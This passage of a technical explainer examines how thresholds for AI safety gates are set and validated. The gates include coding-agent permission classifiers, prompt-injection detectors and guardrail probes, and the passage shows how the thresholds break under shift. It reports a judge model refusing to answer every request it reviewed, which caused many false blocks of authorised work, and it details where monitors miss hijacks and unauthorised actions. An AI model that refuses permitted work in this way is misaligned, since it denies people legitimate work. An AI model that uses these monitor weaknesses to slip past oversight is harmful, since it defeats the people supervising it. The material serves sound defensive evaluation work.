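| Model | Draws below target, simple rule | Draws below target, Learn then Test | Decided without a person per 1,000, simple rule | Decided without a person per 1,000, Learn then Test |
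|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya, as released | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

The guarantee removes a smaller share of automatic decisions when the model is better. It removed about 12% of them for fine-tuned Laya and two thirds for the released version.

Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a review. On one task with a 99% target, switching from the simple rule to the Bayesian one added about 14 reviews per wrong answer avoided with fine-tuned Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev. The number is higher for Jev because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives about three quarters of its answers a probability of exactly 1.00, so no threshold can separate the safer answers in that group from the rest.

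A certified threshold can also be wrong for how the operator weighs misses against false blocks. Learn then Test selects the loosest threshold within the budget, whereas the best threshold under a utility matrix is the one with the lowest expected loss. On one moderation dataset with a 15% budget, Messoudi and Mansar report that Jev's certified threshold allowed 96.8% of harmless prompts, and 12.8% of what it allowed was harmful. A threshold of 0.15 allowed 68.7% of harmless prompts, and 3.3% of what it allowed was harmful. These rates imply that the certified threshold produced 133 fewer false blocks and 56 more misses on the 850 test prompts. It is the better choice of the two only if a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false block.

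The budget limits the average harm among allowed inputs, so some of them can be very risky even when the average is low. An operator with a utility matrix should therefore use Learn then Test to check which thresholds meet a harm budget promised to someone else, and use the matrix to choose among those that pass.

### The case for using the formula instead

If scores are calibrated, the threshold 1/(1+r) needs no search, which avoids picking a threshold that did well on the validation set by luck. This matters most when r is high. Brom and Weigang tested fine-tuned Laya with a wrong action counted as 100 times as bad as a review. The threshold they fitted to 1,000 validation requests gave an average loss equivalent to 0.90 reviews per new request, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold. They attribute the difference to the handful of errors on which the fitted threshold depended.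 The comparison is also noisy, since the gap of 0.31 amounts to about three wrong actions per 1,000 requests. At a ratio of 10:1, where validation errors carry less weight, fitting did slightly better than the formula for Jev.

The formula can fail badly when scores are not calibrated. For the released multilingual version of Laya at 100:1, its cost was 3.04 per request, three times the cost of sending every request to a person. Brom and Weigang then applied temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This reduced the cost to 1.28, which was still higher than the cost of sending every request to a person.

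Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence with a single number, which may improve calibration on average but not near an extreme threshold. For the English version of Laya at 100:1, it raised the formula's cost from 0.83 to 1.01. That result is only suggestive because it depends on there being five wrong answers among 1,000 instead of one.

Using the formula still requires labelled examples to check calibration near the threshold. At r = 100 the threshold is about 1%. Among 300 actions that each have a 1% chance of harm, we would expect three to be harmful, but anything from zero to seven would be unremarkable. The formula's advantage is that a calibration method with one or two fitted numbers can use the whole validation set, while a search for the threshold with the highest utility at a high r depends on a few harmful examples with low scores.

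Good calibration on one task is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. Jev's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points on one of Messoudi and Mansar's moderation datasets and 29 points on a document-filtering dataset.

### Separate thresholds for separate actions

An operator who gives each kind of action its own H also needs a separate threshold for each. Fitting each threshold separately leaves fewer validation examples for each. When Brom and Weigang fitted a threshold for each of 59 kinds of request, each kind had about 17 validation examples. With a 99% target, thresholds chosen by the simple rule missed it in 34% to 85% of splits, and no thresholds passed the Bayesian rule. An operator with few examples can instead calibrate one score on all of them and use the formula with a different r for each kind of action.

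Fitting thresholds for another purpose, such as making a gate use all its options, can lower utility directly. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller that chooses whether an agent should ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. It predicts each option's chance of success, interaction cost and risk of a critical error, then picks the option with the highest predicted utility. It almost never chose to ask (0.2% of decisions) or to make an irreversible change (0.7%).

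Liu and colleagues fitted adjustments on validation tasks so that the controller would choose asking and irreversible changes more often. Asking rose to 10.8% of decisions and irreversible changes to 21.1%, but utility fell by 0.0014 and 0.0066, respectively. These losses are small, but the controller's advantage over the best single fixed option was only 0.0092. An option that a gate rarely uses may be the wrong one in most cases, so a low usage rate is not evidence of a badly placed threshold.

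### Choosing the matrix after seeing the results

A custom utility gives a developer more freedom than F1 does. At an assumed base rate of 1%, for example, auto mode's full pipeline scores better at r = 50 and stage 1 alone scores better at r = 100, and both ratios are easy to defend. A developer who already knows the error rates can pick the ratio that favours their preferred version, perhaps without noticing, and then report a clear win. They can do the same with the value of a correct decision, the penalty for asking a person and the assumed base rate.

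F1's fixed formula only partly protects against misleading scores, because a developer can still choose the positive class, the type of average and the mix of examples after seeing the results.

Tuning can also exploit a mistake in the utility. Liu and colleagues tried their method on a second benchmark and, to save time, cut each simulated run short after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark scores any run that doesn't end by itself as zero. Handing the task to a person ended the run, so it was the only option that could score above zero, and the controllers chose it in all 6,771 decisions. More validation data would not have exposed the problem, because every label came from the same scoring. Liu and colleagues recognised the pattern as an artefact and drew no conclusion about the method from it.

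### Reusing the same examples

Each new prompt, model or threshold that a team tries on the same validation set is another chance to score well by luck. This also applies to judges that answer yes or no, since a team can tune their prompts. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 10%, on the same 20 harmful examples. Each prompt has a 12% chance of catching all 20. If the prompts made their errors independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 93%. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same examples, so the real chance would be lower, but the best result would still make its prompt look more accurate than it is.

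*Agents' Last Doubt* reports an advantage in development that disappeared on new examples. Liu and colleagues repeatedly divided the same 82 families of related tasks into training, validation and test groups. Across 120 such divisions, the controller beat the best fixed option by 0.0092 on average, with a standard error of 0.0016. That standard error measures only how much the result depends on the division. When they resampled whole families, the 95% interval ran from −0.0005 to 0.0374, which includes zero. On 89 families that were new to the controller, the advantage was zero to four decimal places.

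The new families offered less room for improvement, which explains part of the drop in the controller's advantage. But if the controller had captured the same share of the possible gain as before, its advantage would have been 0.0031, and the measurement was precise enough to rule out an advantage that large.

### A validation set unlike real use

Suppose 1% of actions in deployment are harmful, but half of those in the validation set are. If a team minimises total loss on that set with r = 100, it gets the threshold that would suit an operator with r = 9,900 in deployment. Weighting the examples to match the real base rate corrects this, which here means counting each harmless action 99 times as much as each harmful one.

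The mix also changes what a certificate means. Between 44% and 67% of the examples in Messoudi and Mansar's test sets were positives, meaning harmful inputs or relevant documents. Jev's certified threshold on the moderation dataset missed about 18% of harmful prompts, according to the published rates. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 0.2% of allowed prompts would be harmful. But a 15% budget would no longer constrain the gate, because even if it allowed every prompt, only 1% of the allowed prompts would be harmful.

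Weighting can't correct for kinds of action that the validation set lacks. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a classifier that flags an email agent's reply if its wording is too close to the emails the agent has read. It is meant to catch injected instructions that spread from one agent to the next. Xiao chose a threshold that would flag fewer than 2% of 192 legitimate replies, and it flagged none. On 192 other legitimate replies, built from new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 when one model wrote the replies and 69 when another did. This threshold also caught only one of 19 harmful replies, while the default caught 11.

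With no false alarms in 192 replies, a standard calculation would put the true false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, but it assumes the replies are independent, and these came from only 24 templates. If each template counted as one example, the upper limit would be about 12%. A rate that high could explain 15 false alarms but not 69, so the new templates and formats must have made a real difference. An operator who builds validation examples from a few scripts or incidents should count the scripts or incidents when estimating uncertainty.

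Learn then Test also assumes that validation examples and new ones come from the same source. Brom and Weigang checked this with about 3,000 new requests in each of two languages, taken from the same public dataset as their original examples. In four of six cases, the certified thresholds did as well as expected. In the other two, the guarantee did not hold. In one of these, a 99% guarantee for fine-tuned Laya, the thresholds fell short in 30% of draws, even though the model's overall accuracy had dropped only from 97.5% to 96.5%. Changes after deployment can be much larger.

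### Error rates that no threshold produces

Software does not always report a gate's error rates at the threshold the gate will use. DonkeyRail's public code gives error rates at a threshold of 0.5. If no example scores exactly 0.5, the code estimates the rates by linear interpolation between the nearest thresholds it has evaluated. Xiao recounted the errors directly and found that each of the 21 published operating points had at least one wrong error rate.

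Most of these classifiers give many different scores, so the line can be close to the true rate. For the main version, the reported false-positive rate was 2.2% and the true rate was 1.9%. But one simple version can output only two scores. Its reported false-positive rate was 50.0%, while a direct count gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. If 1% of actions were harmful, an operator using the reported rate would expect about 495 false blocks per 1,000 actions instead of 15, and would reject a gate that might be useful. Applying the threshold to every test example and counting the false positives avoids this error.

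### Fixed costs, fresh tests and two loss figures

A team can avoid choosing the matrix to fit the results by writing down H, B, the base rate and the method for choosing a threshold before it runs the test. If H or B is uncertain, it can write down a range. Recording these choices in advance doesn't prevent coding errors, though. Liu and colleagues recorded their commands and pass marks in advance but still had to withdraw one comparison, because the scoring script had divided the tasks differently from the training script and the test groups did not match.

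The test set must be data that nobody has used for tuning. If a team looks at the test results, adjusts the gate and runs the test again, the test set has become a second validation set.

An outside tester can keep the examples secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's auto mode with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the gate. Apollo then retested the gate on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the shared examples.

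Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the secret attacks with the shared ones, so it may slightly overstate the improvement. Anthropic warns that the figure is not a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The announcement gives no false-block rate for the strengthened gate, so an operator can't calculate whether expected loss fell.

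Even on a fresh test set, a single loss figure can't distinguish whether a gate ranks actions poorly, has a badly placed threshold, or both. NIST's speaker-recognition evaluations separate these problems by reporting two costs. The actual cost uses the threshold that follows from the costs and base rate NIST announced beforehand. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test set.

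Suppose two gates take a test with 20 harmful and 2,000 harmless actions at r = 100, with these invented results:

| | Actual loss | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 900 | 400 |
| Gate B | 600 | 550 |

Gate B is the better choice as it stands, because an operator deciding which gate to deploy today should compare actual losses. Gate A seems to rank actions better, and its developer might close most of the gap between 900 and 400 by recalibrating its scores. But the minimum loss comes from a search on the test set, so it is optimistic in the same way as the loss at any fitted threshold. Gate A's lead of 150 in minimum loss is equivalent to one and a half misses, too few to show that it ranks actions better.

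## Why can a threshold that was right in testing be wrong in use?

A threshold suits a particular share of harmful actions, model and kind of request. A fresh test set from the same source as the validation set keeps all three the same, so a classifier can pass its test and still make many more errors a month later if any of them has changed.

### A different base rate

Calibrated scores have the base rate of the calibration examples built into them. If harm is rarer in use, every score is too high. The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

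odds in use = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in calibration),

where the base-rate odds are π/(1 − π).

Suppose a team calibrates a gate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and the gate scores an action at 0.9. The odds from the score are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the base-rate odds in calibration are 1. If one action in a thousand is harmful in use, the base-rate odds become 1/999. The corrected odds are then 9 × 1/999 = 9/999, which is a probability of 0.0089. If allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the gate should block actions whose probability of harm is at least 1/101 = 0.0099. This action falls slightly below that threshold, so the gate should allow it.

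| Base rate in use | What a score of 0.9 becomes | Uncorrected score at which to block, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.083 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.89% | 0.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.99 |

An operator who applied the 0.0099 threshold to uncorrected scores at a base rate of 0.1% would block far too many harmless actions. If someone then starts attacking the agent and the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the threshold on the uncorrected scores should fall from 0.91 to 0.50. A gate that stays at 0.91 will allow too many harmful actions.

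The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless actions have changed, not what either kind looks like. It also requires the new base rate. An operator can estimate that from the share of actions the gate blocks, which equals π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f, but when harm is rare, a small error in the false-block rate can change the estimate greatly. With Anthropic's March error rates and an assumed base rate of 0.1%, auto mode's full pipeline would block 0.48% of actions. If its false-block rate were really 0.3% instead of 0.4%, the same 0.48% would imply a base rate of 0.22%. If it were 0.5%, the estimated base rate would be negative.

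In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm for such changes on language models that choose among fixed options. The alarm compares the mix of answers in each window of 50 decisions with the usual mix. It detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each category was. Detectors based on confidence or on the inputs' content missed these changes. But the changes were large shifts in the mix of news topics. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about one window in 20 would contain a harmful action, so this alarm would probably miss a rise to 0.5%.

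### Updates to the model behind the gate

A classifier's scores can also change when the actions stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with another public version without changing the classifier or its threshold. They defined damage as a false-positive rate that at least doubled or fell by at least half.

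In the first phase, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one, eight of nine thresholds flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before the update. In the second phase, where most updates started from an instruction-following model, two of nine did, and one flagged less than half as many. The phases also differed in how the classifier read the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results. The table shows the largest increase and the largest decrease.

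| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → 0.06% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUC-ROC hardly changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order doesn't change, but many more prompts cross the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, an alarm based on AUC-ROC caught 2% of the damaged thresholds. An alarm based on the average and spread of the scores of stored harmless prompts caught 92%, but also went off for 10% of the undamaged thresholds.

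Damage in this sense can still benefit some operators. At an assumed base rate of 0.1%, the first update in the table adds about 357 false blocks for each miss it prevents, which would benefit an operator with an r above 357. The second removes about 25 false blocks for each miss it adds, which would benefit an operator with an r below 25. But neither operator chose the change, and an AUC-ROC check would not have revealed it.

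Shire and Kim corrected the threshold without new labels by recalculating it from the updated model's scores on 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In all nine first-phase cases, the false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. This method corrects only the false-positive rate, not the rate of missed harmful prompts. After the first update in the table, the classifier with the recalculated threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

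Resetting the threshold using live traffic is riskier than using stored prompts. Shire and Kim tested a repair that adjusts the threshold so that the gate flags the same share of traffic as before. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, the repaired gates caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. Keeping the flagged share fixed makes the threshold less strict when harmful prompts become more common, so the gate misses more of them.

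A judge that answers yes or no has no threshold to reset, but replacing its model can change its error rates unexpectedly. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded requests through Claude Code's gate, with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

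### Other languages and typing errors

Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. When they applied it to the same requests in 51 other locales (combinations of language and region), accepted answers met the 95% target in eight of them.

In English, 96.2% of accepted answers were right, 1.2 percentage points above the promised 95%. Jev still reached 95% in every locale where its accuracy dropped by 1.1 points or less, and fell short wherever accuracy dropped by 1.2 points or more. Its average calibration error stayed between 1 and 3 points in every locale, so an operator who checked only that figure would have seen no problem.

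Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. Brom and Weigang added random typos to 10% of the words, swapped some neighbouring words and removed punctuation and accents. Jev's accuracy in English fell from 96.1% to 94.8%, and thresholds chosen on clean text missed the 95% target in 75% of draws. For the fine-tuned version of Laya, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.9% and the thresholds missed the target in 97% of draws.

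These failure rates count a tiny shortfall the same as a large one, while a utility matrix accounts for the size of each. Typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by 1.3 points, which adds at most 13 wrong actions per 1,000 requests. If a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews, those 13 are equivalent to 130 reviews. In the worst locale, Jev's accuracy fell by 9.4 points, which could add 94 wrong actions per 1,000 requests. Those would be equivalent to 940 reviews, nearly as many as if a person checked every request.

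Calibrating in each language helped but did not solve the problem. The fine-tuned Laya met the guarantee in six locales with a threshold calibrated on English, and in 20 with a separate threshold for each locale, set using Learn then Test. Training on text with typing errors raised Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no measurable loss on clean text.

### The independent test of auto mode

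*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) reports the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but left some doubt about which targets the agent could touch or how risky the work was. The agent made 253 changes. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), whereas Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%.

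Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never saw. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without a check, and agents sometimes edited a file when the command they expected was missing. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts, and the rest of this table follows from the paper's published rates.

| | Beyond authorisation | Authorised |
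|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| File edit, no classifier check | 51 | 42 |

Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, so the edits account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two figures. Most of the gap comes from the kind of action tested. A person had already recognised each of Anthropic's 52 harmful actions as wrong. Ji and colleagues built cases that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. On those, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not present their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

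Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's gate missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. The Claude Code figure is very uncertain, because the same gate missed 10 and then 16 of those 24 actions when the researchers sent them through twice more.

Yang and colleagues also found a likely cause. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not specify whose files to delete. Changing the threshold cannot make up for a missing rule, but both error rates fell when they added one sentence stating the permitted scope.

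| Gate | Misses without the rule | Misses with it | False blocks without | False blocks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentences state the same rules that the benchmark uses to label actions, so these results are for users who write down every restriction correctly, which few will do.

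An operator should therefore look at the requests their own agents receive before using either 17% or 81%. If a fifth of the unauthorised actions came from ambiguous requests like these and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the classifier's miss rate would be about 28%.

### New kinds of attack

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how much error rates change when the kind of attack changes. It tested three released prompt-injection detectors and a general language model acting as a judge. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed. The table gives miss rates for four kinds of attack. The last column shows how well each detector's scores separated hijacks from harmless documents.

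| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Scams or misinformation in documents | Hijacks in documents | AUC-ROC on hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% | 0.59 |
| Language-model judge | 31% | 8% | 47% | 81% | 0.91 |

False positives changed as well. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents at the threshold that had flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

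The last column shows two problems that need different remedies. The three specialised detectors were little better than chance, or worse, at ranking hijacks above harmless documents, so moving their thresholds would not help much. The judge ranked hijacks well but gave nearly everything a low score. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hijacks.

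The detectors gave the attacks they missed average scores of 1% or less, so a reviewer who checked only the doubtful cases would not have seen them. Biswas argues that the usual calibration error hides these confident misses. For the larger Prompt Guard on scams and misinformation, the error was 0.06 over all inputs and 0.91 over the attacks alone. The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 7% of the inputs were attacks. A detector that scored every input at 7% would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an error of 0.93 on the attacks.

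The inputs that Prompt Guard allowed are better evidence of poor calibration. They all scored below 0.4%, but the published counts imply that about 1.9% of them were attacks. At r = 100, a gate should block anything with a 1.9% chance of harm.

### A custom utility at an unseen hospital

Choosing the right utility does not prevent these failures. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, which asked teams to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, six hours before doctors recognised it. The organisers scored entries with a utility function designed for this task. Teams had 40,336 patient records from two hospital systems, and the organisers tested their programs on 22,761 hidden records from three. According to PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019), each team had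 ten submissions in the official phase, scored on only part of the test data. This limited how closely teams could tune their programs to that data.

*Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* reports that the top five entries had average utilities of 0.40 to 0.43 at the two familiar hospitals. It also reports that one team's utility fell from 0.522 on the public data to 0.364 on hidden data, and attributes the drop to the third hospital. That result is secondhand and covers only one team. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the team chose its model for its score on the public data, so it does not isolate the effect of moving to a new hospital.

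### Actions that never run

A gate also removes some of the evidence that its operator could use to check it, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. In the first example, the gate blocked 40 harmful actions and allowed 10. An operator who counts only incidents sees 10 among 920 allowed actions, a rate of 1.1%, and may conclude that the gate is unnecessary, even though 5% of the proposed actions were harmful.

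The gate sends cases to a person because they are doubtful, so, as Brom and Weigang point out, the error rate among these cases misrepresents the error rate among accepted answers. Their monitors therefore used only a random 5% sample of accepted answers. When they reset thresholds using all recent labels, which contained too many hard cases, the guarantee failed more often. Weighting each label based on its chance of being collected helped correct this for one of the two damaging changes they tested.

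For some actions, an operator can observe the harm and then undo it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a setup that rolls back each blocked command and tells the agent why. An operator with a similar setup could record what a command changed before reversing it. This works for files and databases but not for emails or payments.

A stricter threshold also changes which actions the gate checks next, because the agent tries something else after a block. Replaying old logs through a new gate shows how it would classify the old actions, but not what the agent would have proposed instead. The base rate of unauthorised actions can change too. When Yang and colleagues reran whole tasks with the scope rules included, the three agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Users also adapt, for example by writing broader permissions after a few false blocks.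 An operator can measure these effects by giving the new gate to a random share of sessions and comparing complete outcomes.

### Rechecking the threshold in each period

Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In one case new kinds of request began to arrive, and in another, two pairs of request types swapped labels. They checked whether every later window of 500 requests met the promised 95% accuracy. Losses are given per request, counting 10 for a wrong action and 1 for each review or audit.

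| Method | Windows below 95%, new requests | Windows below 95%, swapped labels | Cost, new requests | Cost, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% | 96% | 0.920 | 0.883 |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 0.720 | 0.806 |
| Recheck the threshold in every window | 37% | 21% | 0.668 | 0.773 |
| Recalibrate, discounting old labels quickly | 26% | 22% | 0.728 | 0.762 |

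Rechecking with Learn then Test reduced the total cost by 27% and 12%, even though it used 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests. The comparison favours the second row because it leaves out the cost of retraining. Brom and Weigang treat the advantage of rechecking as exploratory, because the method had come last in their preliminary runs on shorter streams. Rechecking still left more than a third of windows below the target when new kinds of request arrived, so a person would have to decide whether to keep using the model.

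This method is harder to apply to a gate that screens for rare harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a window of 500 actions contains 0.5 harmful actions on average, far too few to recheck the miss rate. The operator can still recheck the false-block rate on recent traffic, and can replay a stored set of known harmful actions to see whether misses have changed, though that set will not include new kinds of harm.

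### Auditing allowed and blocked actions

Auditing a small sample of blocked actions can give a rough estimate of a classifier's precision. At an assumed base rate of 0.1%, auto mode's full pipeline would block about 4,800 of every million actions, and about 17% of those would be harmful. A sample of 200 blocks would therefore contain about 34 harmful ones.

Audits of allowed actions take far more work. The same pipeline would miss 170 harmful actions among about 995,000 allowed ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 5,900 randomly chosen actions to find one miss. An operator can find more misses by sampling more heavily from the allowed actions with the highest scores, then weighting the results to correct for each action's chance of being sampled. Some of the sample should still come from low-scoring actions, because the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed would all have been among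 them.

Small audits are also slow to reveal a change. Brom and Weigang's 5% sample gave about 25 labels per window. With so few labels, their automatic system first retrained the model a median of 1,924 requests after new kinds of request appeared, and 2,792 requests after the labels swapped.

### Abstaining under shift

A gate can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Saeed and colleagues trained a small model to predict errors from signals such as the gap between the two most likely answers. They used Learn then Test to choose the predicted risk of error above which the system abstains, aiming for errors in at most 10% of the answers it gave. They then tested the system on nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs each, or 27 tests per language model.

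| Language model and risk score | Tests over 10% errors | Inputs answered | Average error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, highest probability only | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Smaller model, learned score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% |
| Larger model, highest probability only | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Larger model, learned score | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |

The learned score made a large difference for the smaller model but little for the larger one. A more elaborate version, which set the threshold by how unfamiliar an input looked, exceeded the target in 4 and 6 tests for the two models, so detecting unfamiliar inputs added little. Applying the stricter of two thresholds to every input reduced this to 3 and 2 tests, but it lowered the share of inputs the larger model answered from 60.1% to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results and present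 it as one that still needs to be confirmed.

Abstaining on 44% to 62% of inputs is a serious drawback. Without abstention, the two models were wrong on about 36% and 20% of the shifted inputs, so the averages imply roughly two to three abstentions for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if a capable person handles the abstentions and errors do serious harm. With a 5% target, the version that took unfamiliarity into account answered almost none of the shifted inputs.

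Abstention also missed many cases in which every available answer was wrong. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, the systems with the learned score abstained on only 36% and 17% of inputs. The eBay study found the same weakness in gates that send doubtful inputs to a reviewer, because the gates made many of their errors with high confidence.
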